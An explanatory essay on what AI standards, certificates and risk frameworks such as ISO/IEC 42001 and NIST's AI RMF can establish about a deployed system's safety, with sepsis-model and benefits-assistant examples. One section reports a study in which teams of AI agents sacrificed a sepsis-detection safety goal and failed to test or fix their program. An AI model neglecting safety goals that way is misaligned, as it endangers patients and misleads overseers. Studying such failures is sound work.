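# Can AI standards show that a particular deployed system is safe?

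## What AI standards are and what they can be applied to

A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets out terms, guidance, requirements or test methods for repeated use. The main international standards for artificial intelligence date from 2022 and 2023, whereas lifts and electric irons have had standards for decades.

Companies that sell AI systems already cite AI standards. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that reads the notes on incoming patients and suggests whom a doctor should see first. The supplier shows a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and says its developers follow the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both claims may be true, but the hospital wants to know whether this version of the tool will be safe on its own wards. To judge how much the claims help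 with that, it has to know what kind of document each one refers to and what, if anything, somebody checked.

### Who writes the documents

Most international standards for AI come from two bodies in Geneva. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical technology. They set up a joint subcommittee for AI, SC 42, in 2017. ISO says that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the subcommittee's secretariat, and that SC 42's documents are available to dozens of other committees, on subjects from lifts to radiotherapy equipment. Outside organisations in liaison with SC 42 include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. In *AI Overview*, the subcommittee's chair, Wael Diab, says that each country has one vote.

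CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their AI committee, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The European Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The standards are meant to support the EU's AI Act. If a system follows them, authorities will presume that it meets the legal requirements they cover. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft the standards.

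NIST, a US government agency, has a voluntary AI framework. It has also tested the accuracy of privately developed face-recognition software since 2002, according to *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency.

An ISO or IEC standard begins as a proposal. Under the procedures in ISO/IEC (2026), the proposal goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and, normally, at least four or five of them promise to provide experts. A working group writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and then every national body has twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are positive and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Negative votes without technical reasons do not count. Technical changes after this vote require another vote.

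Standards committees seek consensus, which is weaker than unanimity. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement that no important interest group persistently opposes on a matter of substance. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto, and the committee's leaders judge whether agreement exists. The resulting standard may not contain the safety limit a buyer hopes to find. For example, how many emergencies a triage tool may miss is a question of values as well as engineering, and NTIA observes that standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions and may not be equipped to.

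The process is also slow, typically taking about three years from proposal to publication. SC 42 published its basic vocabulary in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. According to the records of the German standards body DIN, work on adding terms for generative AI began in May 2024. The enquiry on that draft, ISO/IEC (2025), closed in November 2025, and the catalogue entry lists March 2027 for European publication.

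### "Shall" and "should"

Much hangs on two small verbs. The drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021) reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company that departs from a "shall" can no longer claim to conform; one that ignores a "should" still can. (Publication alone obliges nobody to do either. A standard becomes binding when a law or a contract refers to it.)

Requirements must also be checkable. Drafters may not write "sufficiently strong", because that is a matter of opinion, and they may not specify a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test could verify it in a reasonably short time. Where possible, they must specify how a product performs rather than how it is designed, so a standard for tables would set criteria for strength and stability without requiring four wooden legs. They should usually prefer tests on the finished product to requirements on how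 it is made.

These rules are hard to apply to AI. A standard could not include "The system shall be safe", since nobody could verify it. A committee can fairly easily write checkable requirements about a company's records and procedures, but writing them about the software's behaviour is much harder. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists some of the reasons: the same model can give different outputs for the same input, evaluation methods are immature, and providers update their models often. This probably helps explain why so much of the published material concerns organisations.

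### What each kind of document addresses

ISO/IEC 22989 is meant as a common terminology for people who write other standards or need to understand one another (ISO/IEC, 2023). CEN has adopted it in Europe without changes. A contract can use its terms correctly or incorrectly, but the standard contains nothing that a triage tool could pass or fail.

ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on process. In it, ISO/IEC (2023) advise organisations on how they "should" identify and treat risks from AI, and add that any organisation can adapt the advice to its own context. Like NIST's framework, it is a risk framework, a type of document that gives terms and steps for dealing with risk, usually without pass or fail limits. An organisation can follow such guidance well or badly, but an auditor has no requirements to check it against. There was earlier confusion about whether organisations could be certified to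 ISO 26000, on social responsibility. ANSI's *It's crystal clear* (2010) explained that ISO 26000 is guidance and contains no requirements to certify against. For the same reason, a supplier's certificate to ISO/IEC 23894 would not show that the supplier had met any requirements in that standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so its requirements apply to an organisation's policies and processes. ISO/IEC (2023) intend it for organisations of any size that provide or use products containing AI. The supplier's and the hospital's management systems can therefore both conform to it, but neither certificate would cover the triage tool itself. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes ISO 9001* makes the same distinction for ISO 9001, the best-known standard of this type, whose requirements apply to a company's quality system and not to its products. The drafting rules also prohibit product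 standards from making conformity depend on a quality management standard.

A product standard sets requirements for the product or system itself, so a single system can meet or fail them. Many such standards exist for ordinary goods. The series that the drafters use as their model has a general part for all the appliances it covers and further parts for irons, spin extractors and dishwashers. AI has far fewer product standards so far. Some of the standards that the Commission has requested, such as those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, concern systems, but their usefulness for judging whether a particular system is safe depends largely on whether the finished texts contain limits that a system can fail.

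Test-method standards prescribe how to measure something. A test conforms if the laboratory followed the prescribed procedure. The result is a number, and judging it a pass or a fail requires an acceptance criterion, the stated limit between tolerable and intolerable risk or performance. NTIA points out that when any standard lacks such limits, people downstream cannot assume from compliance that the supplier has managed the risks acceptably.

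Bisconti and Galisai think a general AI standard could not include the numerical limits. A horizontal standard, one meant for all sectors and kinds of AI, has to serve both content moderation and medical diagnosis, and a rate of misses that is acceptable in moderation would be unacceptable in diagnosis. They would leave the limits to sector standards, each for one field of use, much as irons and dishwashers have their own parts of a standard.

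### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment means checking something against stated requirements. According to ISO/IEC (2020), the object can be a product, process, person, organisation or claim. Its vocabulary also classifies the checks by who carries them out.

A supplier that checks itself is doing a first-party assessment, and the statement it issues is called a declaration. A consultant working under the supplier's control still counts as first party. If the hospital audits the supplier, or has someone do so on its behalf, the assessment is second-party, and the vocabulary has no special name for the resulting statement. Certification is a statement by a third party, a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. CASCO's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from ISO's committee on conformity assessment, treats certification as one option among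 several, with the choice depending on the level of risk, the customer's demands and the law. Committees must write requirements so that any of these parties could do the check. ISO does not carry out these assessments, and its *Conformity assessment* refers companies that want a certificate to outside certification bodies.

Accreditation is one step further removed from the deployed system. An authoritative body, usually a national one, attests that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems to the general requirements for certifying management systems. Accreditation is optional, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*. It gives the hospital a reason to trust that the auditors were competent, but it adds no information about the triage tool.

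Every certificate also has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, so a genuine certificate from an accredited body may not cover what the buyer thinks it does. It may also no longer be valid, since certifiers maintain a certificate by repeating their checks and can suspend or withdraw it. According to ISO/IEC, even a current certificate provides no legal guarantee by itself.

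### The model and the system

The word "AI" covers both a model and the system around it, so it is easy to mistake which one somebody has checked. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The system is what people use, and it consists of the model together with its instructions, filters, data sources, connected tools and screens. The hospital's supplier may well have built its tool on a language model that another company trained. If so, test scores for that model are evidence about only one part of the tool.

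Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a model that predicts when equipment will fail. Its direct effect is small. The risk comes from how operators interpret the estimate, how maintenance schedules change in response to warnings, and how false alarms reduce trust. The same model might do good in one factory and harm in another. ISO/IEC 23894 likewise advises organisations to consider the whole system and its effects on its surroundings.

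Responsibility for the system is also divided. Under the AI Act, the provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it in its own work. In the example, the supplier is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The provider controls the design and decides when to release a new version. The deployer knows the patients, the night staffing and how tired nurses respond to on-screen warnings. These are part of the operating context, which is the task, people, data, tools and human checks surrounding a system. Judging whether the system is safe on the wards requires knowledge from both the provider and the deployer.

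### Three answers to test

One view is that standards can, at least in principle, show that a particular deployed system is safe. Experts agree in advance on what a safe product has to do, and an independent body checks the product against those requirements, so buyers do not have to check it themselves. People routinely buy electric irons on this basis. On this view, AI only needs more and better standards of the same kind.

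The opposite answer is that no standard could show that a particular deployed system is safe. Committees write standards for systems they have never seen, in settings they cannot list. Most AI standards so far concern how companies conduct themselves, and a supplier could follow all of them and still deliver a tool that misses heart attacks in one hospital's patients.

A middle position is that a committee can specify how people must judge a particular system, including the hazards to look for, the tests to run and the records to keep, but leave the judgement to those who apply the standard. Bisconti and Galisai come close to this position. They want horizontal standards to set the methods and the structure of the evidence, and sector standards to set the limits. They also want each provider to maintain a safety case (they call it an assurance case), a structured argument, backed by evidence,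 that the system is safe enough for its use.

Their proposal also shows a weakness in this middle position. They imagine a clinical standard that specifies the tests, the range of patient populations and the minimum sensitivity. Once a tool meets these requirements, it is not obvious what is left to judge, and conformity looks very much like the safety verdict itself. A defender of the middle position would have to identify a remaining question, such as whether the conditions in the standard match those on the hospital's wards, or whether the hospital should accept the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

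## Why safety depends on the system and its setting

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, defines safety for committees that write about it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A tolerable risk is one that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society".

A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. ISO/IEC say it is a mistake to think "safe" means protected from all hazards, and they advise committees to avoid the adjective where they can. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" because a buyer may read "safety helmet" as a promise that nothing will go wrong.

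The definition has a practical consequence for a hospital that is buying a triage tool. The claim that the tool is safe is incomplete until it specifies three things:

- **The system version.** Particular software causes or prevents the harm, and the supplier may change that software next month.
- **The operating context.** The probability of harm depends on who is exposed to a hazard and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. If the tool overlooks a heart attack, the patient is in less danger where a doctor sees everyone within ten minutes than where people wait four hours.
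- **The acceptance criterion.** Somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. In the IEC's online vocabulary, a note to the entry for the safety of electrical energy storage systems, Electropedia's *safety* (2023), recommends defining intolerable risk "case by case".

A complete claim might be that version 3.2 of the tool, used for adults in this emergency department with a nurse checking every recommendation, wrongly ranks as non-urgent no more than 2 in every 1,000 patients who need a doctor at once. The numbers are invented, but a hospital could check a claim of this kind and might find it false. Nobody can check "the tool is safe" until someone specifies the version, the patients, where and how the tool is used, and the acceptable error rate.

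*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for AI researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, also records a consensus that safety depends on context. In one of its examples, a robot spilling water is a nuisance in a laboratory but can do more harm in the home of someone who needs assistance.

### An argument against relying on general documents

If a safety claim needs all three parts, there is a short argument that no general document on AI can establish one:

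1. Whether a deployed system is safe depends on its version, its operating context and the acceptance criterion.
2. A general document fixes none of these.
3. If a document leaves open something on which a claim depends, conformity with the document cannot entail the claim.

It follows that a system or its supplier can conform to a general standard while the system is unsafe in a particular setting. The reasoning is valid, so the strength of the argument depends on whether its premises are true.

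One terrible result can be enough to rule a system out in every setting. A tool that recommended a lethal dose to one patient in ten would be unsafe in any hospital, whatever criterion the managers had chosen. This apparent exception to the dependence on context applies only to verdicts of "unsafe", because a verdict of "safe everywhere" would have to hold in every setting, including those nobody has looked at.

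Management-system standards and risk frameworks fix none of the three parts, but many product standards fix at least one. According to ISO/IEC, drafters have to decide whether the standard's users will assess the risk or the committee will do it for specific, known hazards. A committee that assesses the risk can set a limit, such as the distance within which a machine travelling at 20 km/h has to stop. It also has to consider the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which together describe a type of operating context.

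A standards committee can't know which version of a triage tool a hospital ward is running, or whether the ward resembles the setting the committee had in mind, so the hospital needs evidence on both points. These gaps hardly matter for an electric iron, because irons from one production line are much alike and people use them in much the same way everywhere.

The remaining premise is nearly a truth of logic, but entailment is a very demanding standard. No inspection entails that an aircraft will land safely, and people still have good reasons to fly. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers of automated driving cannot foresee every situation on the road, so they can reduce the remaining risk but never eliminate it. The argument therefore refutes the claim that a general certificate proves the tool safe, but not the weaker claim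 that the certificate makes safety somewhat more likely. The weaker claim depends on whether suppliers with certificates build fewer dangerous tools, which logic cannot settle.

### One classifier, two wards

A calculation shows how much the setting can matter even when the software stays the same. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, finds 90% of the patients who have a condition and correctly clears 95% of those who do not. Two wards use it, one where 20% of patients have the condition and one where 1% do.

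| Per 1,000 patients | Ward with 20% prevalence | Ward with 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 | 10 |
| Found | 180 | 9 |
| Missed | 20 | 1 |
| False alarms | 40 | about 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 82% | about 15% |

In general, if the classifier finds a share $s$ of cases and clears a share $c$ of non-cases, and a share $p$ of patients have the condition, then the share of alarms that are right is

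$$\frac{sp}{sp+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

When the condition is rare, $p$ is small and the false alarms swamp the true ones.

The tool misses twenty patients per thousand on the ward with more cases and one per thousand on the ward with fewer. But on the ward with fewer cases, more than five alarms in six are false. Staff there will soon notice this and may start to ignore the alarms. A hospital that limits the number of missed patients per thousand could accept the tool on the ward with fewer cases and reject it on the other. A hospital that limits the share of false alarms could make the opposite decision using the same accurate figures from the supplier.

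The example also assumes that the 90% and the 95% hold on both wards, which is more favourable to the supplier than real conditions tend to be.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

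The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the hospital's researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

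The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between Epic's figure and the Michigan team's to different definitions. Epic's developers had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The Michigan figure was more useful to a buyer, because a hospital wants a warning before its doctors have noticed the problem.

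That study covered one medical centre and a fairly simple statistical model. Other hospitals got quite different results with the same product. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which used a different method and was designed so that hospitals could tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one on every measure at all four sites, with an AUC ranging from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland.

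The sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed more cases. When each site's alarm was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct.

Prevalence alone does not explain that spread, because the rates that the two-ward example held constant also differed between hospitals. Among the patients in the analysis, sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, which by itself would have made MetroHealth's alarms less reliable. But 20% of them were right, compared with 13% at Michigan, because the model correctly cleared 96% of the patients without sepsis at MetroHealth and only 83% at Michigan.

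All four health systems had also tuned version 2 on their own records before switching it on, so each was running the model with different parameters. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each institution validate the model locally. This seems right, because when a hospital buys version 2, nobody has yet tested it with the parameters that hospital will use.

### Robust to what?

Suppliers often describe their systems as "robust", a word that leaves the same details unspecified as "safe". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites an ISO/IEC report on neural networks that describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system can literally do that. The paper divides robustness into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what.

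"Of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. A filter that picks out videos for children may block some harmless ones, but it must not let harmful ones through. A shop may accept false alerts from software that looks for shoplifters, as long as the software catches most thieves. Testers should therefore watch for different errors in the two systems, even if both face the same disturbance, such as poor image quality.

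"To what" refers to the disturbances the system has to withstand, which, according to Tamponi and colleagues, depend on the use case, the data and the type of model. They compare two published studies, each of a classifier for detecting disease in medical images. Both classifiers were convolutional neural networks, a common design for analysing images.

One classifier examined tissue slides for kidney cancer. Its researchers were concerned about adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to produce a wrong answer. They tried six kinds of attack at three strengths each and counted how often the attacks succeeded. The other classifier looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers were concerned about a change of population, so they trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. The two tests had little in common except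 the final measurement, an AUC before and after the disturbance. Even if the kidney classifier resisted all six attacks, that would not show how well it works on patients from another country.

The comparison is limited because the two groups of researchers chose what to study, and their choices do not prove that each system faces only one kind of threat. Somebody could tamper with an X-ray, and a slide classifier could be used on an unfamiliar population. This makes it harder for a supplier to support a claim of general robustness, since a single system may need both sets of tests. Tamponi and colleagues want standards for particular fields to specify the relevant disturbances.

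### The same model in a different configuration

A system can also change while its model and task stay the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with teams of agents. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

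The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to give up one of the goals.

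Teams of agents sacrificed more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The drop was about 35 points with two other Claude models, and 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of all five models, at 3 points. Nobody could have predicted these gaps from the single-agent results alone, and the results on one task were a poor guide to the other.

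Srinivasan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap and found that agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the recommender results less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

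The study used only Claude models, and it deliberately set incompatible goals, which make a bad outcome more likely than in ordinary work. It is still good evidence that the "version" in a safety claim has to include the number of agents, their instructions and the division of work, as well as the name of the model.

How people reach a model can matter too. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good released results from a test of 151,872 answers that seven AI services gave to voters' questions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The following month NPR reported, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test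 used its developer interface, through which other companies' software calls the model. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results through the web interface.

Meta raised a similar objection in 2024, after a group of officials and experts rated the election answers of five models, including Meta's. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used developer interfaces.

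If the nonprofit is right about the web results, the interface made little difference in the Claude case. But both sides thought the configuration could have changed the answers, and finding out meant testing the other configuration. Which result matters depends on the product a person uses. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts election questions at about 0.51% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app, and the people who ask them there need to know how the app performs. For people who use another company's product built on the developer interface, a test without the app's safeguards may be closer to what they will get.

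### Findings that travel with a model

Still, people can learn some things about a system without testing it in place, because some properties stay with a model wherever it is used. If a model has learned how to make a nerve agent, every product built on it contains that knowledge. One product may have filters that keep the knowledge from users, but the next may lack them. Likewise, if a model tends to deceive people in one realistic test, anyone planning to use it elsewhere has reason to worry.

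In ISO/IEC vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm, however small the risk. Dangerous knowledge in an AI system is a hazard, and a laboratory can detect it without knowing anything about the eventual users. But the size of the risk depends on who can access the knowledge and what obstacles they face.

Evidence that a model is safe transfers to new settings less well than evidence that it is dangerous. One clear demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Failing to find the ability is weaker evidence, since a deployer may later connect the model to tools that supply what it lacked. Good behavior seems especially likely to break down in a new setting. The same Claude models that were fairly careful alone became careless in teams.

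Comparisons between versions of a model can also hold in many places. Epic's second model outperformed its first at four very different health systems, so a fifth hospital could reasonably expect the same. But the hospital could not tell from this result which threshold to use or how many of its alarms would be false.

### Safety without a specification

Some people who work on AI safety go further and argue that calling a model "safe" means nothing until someone has specified what it must and must not do. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load, temperature range and length of time, and a rod that gives way within those limits has failed. Language models have no comparable specification. Experts can attack a model and list the faults they find, but without a specification they can't determine whether it passes. On this view, a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without stating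 its safe uses and checking it against a suitable standard.

That last step faces a good objection. If the rod were already part of a car and nobody had ever written the standard for it, the rod would be just as strong and the car just as safe. The builder would only lack a good reason to trust the rod, so using it would be reckless. The definition in Guide 51 supports this objection, since it refers to risk and to what society tolerates and does not require that anyone has checked. A model without a specification is more accurately called "unverified" than "unsafe". The difference may matter little to a buyer, because a hospital should not put an unverified triage tool on its wards either.

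Another reply is that only a model's applications can be safe or unsafe, not the model itself. This fits the triage tool well, but is less suited to the model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, because its developer has a hazard to deal with before anyone has chosen an application.

A standard can also be careless, and a rod that meets it can still snap. Meeting a standard therefore supports the claim that something is safe for a particular purpose only if the standard is reasonable, and nobody has a formal test for that.

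## What shared vocabularies and risk frameworks settle

The hospital's supplier said that its developers follow NIST's framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST calls "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Its core lists 72 outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems. NIST groups them under four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern concerns the whole organisation, but the other three can be applied to a single system, so they should help the organisation judge that system.

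### A benefits assistant and the four functions

Suppose a city's housing office wants an AI assistant to read claims for rent support and recommend whether to pay, refuse or ask for more documents. A caseworker makes the final decision.

| Function | What NIST asks for | What the office has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | People responsible for AI risk, trained staff, an inventory of systems, a safe way to retire them | The names, the policies and the budget |
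| Map | A record of the purpose, setting, users, likely harms and benefits, human oversight and tolerable risk | Knowledge of its claimants and caseworkers, and the limit on risk |
| Measure | Tests of the main risks in conditions like those of real use, and a record of risks that nobody will measure | The test cases, the metrics and the sample size |
| Manage | A decision on whether to go ahead, treatment of the main risks, monitoring, a way to switch the system off | The decision, the money for repairs and the trigger for switching off |

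Under Map, the office has to consider people who never use the software. It decides that the worst likely error is refusing someone who is entitled to support, since a family could lose its flat. It then sets a limit of 0.5% on the share of eligible claimants it may wrongly refuse. NIST wants the office to write this limit down but does not suggest a number. NIST's example of a system requirement at this stage is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". An ISO committee would probably have to reject that requirement because there is no way to check whether a system meets it.

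Under Measure, the office tests the assistant on 2,000 past claims from people who turned out to be eligible, with caseworkers reviewing the recommendations as they would in practice. The caseworkers wrongly refuse 14 claimants, or 0.7%, which is over the limit. A neighbouring city gets the same result with the same tool but goes ahead because its limit is 1%, and both cities have followed the framework. (All these numbers are invented.)

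Neither city should be very sure of its result. With 14 errors in 2,000 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 1.2%, a range that includes both limits. NIST asks for measures of uncertainty alongside test results, but it leaves users to decide how large a sample they need and what to do when the result is this close.

Under Manage, the first office has to decide how to respond to the risk. It could have a second caseworker check every refusal, or drop the assistant. NIST also lists accepting a risk as a possible response, and asks organisations to consider workable alternatives that do not involve AI. For example, if caseworkers without the assistant wrongly refuse 2% of eligible claimants, rejecting the assistant because of its 0.7% error rate would leave claimants worse off.

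### Who sets the limit

NIST says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. In the housing example, however, the office sets the tolerance for risk that falls mostly on the claimants.

NIST says organisations should follow their sector's or profession's risk limits where these exist, and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance". It concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply in some contexts where people cannot agree on a tolerance. Its one general instruction to stop applies when severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. The organisation should then safely halt development and deployment until it can manage the risks.

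It is also hard to know what a supplier means by "following" the framework. NIST says the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them. A supplier could write some policies under Govern, test nothing, and truthfully say it uses the framework. No certification exists that would distinguish it from a supplier that had done more.

The claim can still have legal consequences. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised the framework as a basis for a legal defence, though the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

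NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page, but had not published a new version by early December 2026. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above the online text. Those deletions would affect the advice on diverse teams under Govern but would not add any limits on risk.

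NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to a sector, a technology or a use. Its 2024 profile for generative AI covers twelve areas of risk and proposes more than two hundred actions, according to Dhiman. In April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that by May the agency had also begun work on sets of security controls for agentic, predictive and generative systems.

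A profile would be a natural place to set a limit, because it can describe one kind of use. But NIST says the critical-infrastructure profile will guide operators towards practices "to consider", which suggests that operators will still choose their own limits.

### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000 is a general guide to managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. The housing office would do much the same work if it followed them: choose criteria for acceptable risk, identify and analyse the risks, compare them with the criteria, treat them and keep monitoring them. The office would again have to supply the criteria and the evidence, and make the decision itself.

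These documents differ mainly in how they define "risk." ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. Guide 51 defines it only in terms of harm. NIST combines the two ideas. Its definition allows for positive or negative consequences, but the risk of a bad event depends on how likely and how large the harm is.

Suppose the supplier updates the assistant, and the office compares the two versions on 10,000 claims:

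| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused | 50 | 90 |
| Ineligible people paid | 300 | 100 |
| Average wait | 12 days | 5 days |

The office's stated objectives are to decide claims quickly and avoid paying people who do not qualify. Its finance director applies the ISO 31000 definition of risk to those objectives and reports that the update reduces risk. A tenants' association, which measures harm to claimants, finds 80% more wrongful refusals and reports that the update increases risk. The director and the association agree on every figure in the table. If the contract bars updates that "increase risk" without defining the term, the supplier and the tenants' association will interpret the clause in opposite ways.

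The office could include fair treatment of claimants in its objectives, which would bring the two findings closer together. ISO 31000 allows this but leaves the choice of objectives to the organisation.

"Robustness" causes similar trouble. NIST uses an ISO/IEC definition under which a robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". A supplier that tested the assistant on blurred scans and misspelt names could call it robust under that definition, but not under the one that Tamponi and colleagues criticised, which requires a system to maintain its performance under any circumstances.

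### Safe enough, and allowed to run

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that an organisation can comply fully with NIST's framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital, a power grid or border control. Following the framework produces descriptions of risks and plans for reducing them, but not a licence to deploy. Saparning makes the same objection to ISO standards.

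The argument conflates whether the system is safe enough with whether anyone has permission to use it. An organisation that did everything under Measure would have an answer about safety. NIST asks it to test the system in conditions similar to deployment, and the system should be "demonstrated to be safe", with a remaining risk no greater than the organisation's tolerance. The housing office did this testing and found that its system was not safe enough.

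But the office chose the limit that its answer depends on, and the city next door reached the opposite answer. Neither city obtained permission from anyone, and a voluntary framework cannot give it. Saparning is therefore right that the framework lacks thresholds and cannot authorise a deployment, but wrong to suggest that full compliance leaves the safety question unanswered. An organisation that complies fully does get an answer, though nobody else has to accept it.

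Saparning contrasts this too sharply with aviation, where regulators issue airworthiness certificates rather than asking airlines to map their risks, and with banking, where they impose capital requirements. Regulators in both fields combine fixed requirements with risk management. US airlines also have to run safety management systems, in which they identify hazards and control risks. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, with its own lexicon, illustrative risk tiers and sections on testing and outside vendors.

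Saparning proposes scoring each deployment from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk ($R$), alignment with human goals and professional norms ($A$), effects on third parties ($E$), human control ($C$) and auditability ($T$). The authorities approve the deployment if

$$\min(R,A,E,C,T)\ge\tau$$

where $\tau$ stands for the limits that a jurisdiction sets for that field. A good score on one dimension cannot make up for a bad score on another. (Since $R$ and $E$ measure harm, their scores have to be reversed for the rule to make sense.) In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also clear the limit.

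That last condition settles a question that NIST leaves open. If a regulator applied it to the housing offices, even the city with the 1% limit would have to reject the assistant, because the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%.

The rule still needs a value for $\tau$. Saparning moves the choice from the organisation to a public authority. This has advantages, because both cities would face the same limit and claimants could challenge it politically. But the authority would have to justify the number, and someone would have to find a valid way to score a benefits assistant's "alignment" out of 100.

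### Naming a risk and testing for it

Another criticism of risk frameworks is that they examine how an organisation works instead of how its software behaves. The definition of risk management that NIST quotes from ISO 31000 gives this some support, since it refers to activities to "direct and control an organization with regard to risk". Dhiman likewise classifies NIST's framework as governing the risk-management function, whereas the EU's AI Act governs systems and the parties responsible for them.

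The criticism fits Govern, which contains 19 of the 72 statements, but it fits Measure much less well. Measure's 22 statements include evaluating a system's safety, security, privacy and bias, monitoring it in operation, and having people other than its front-line developers assess it. The framework is therefore more than a vocabulary. But NIST does not give procedures for these tests, and an organisation can carry them out badly.

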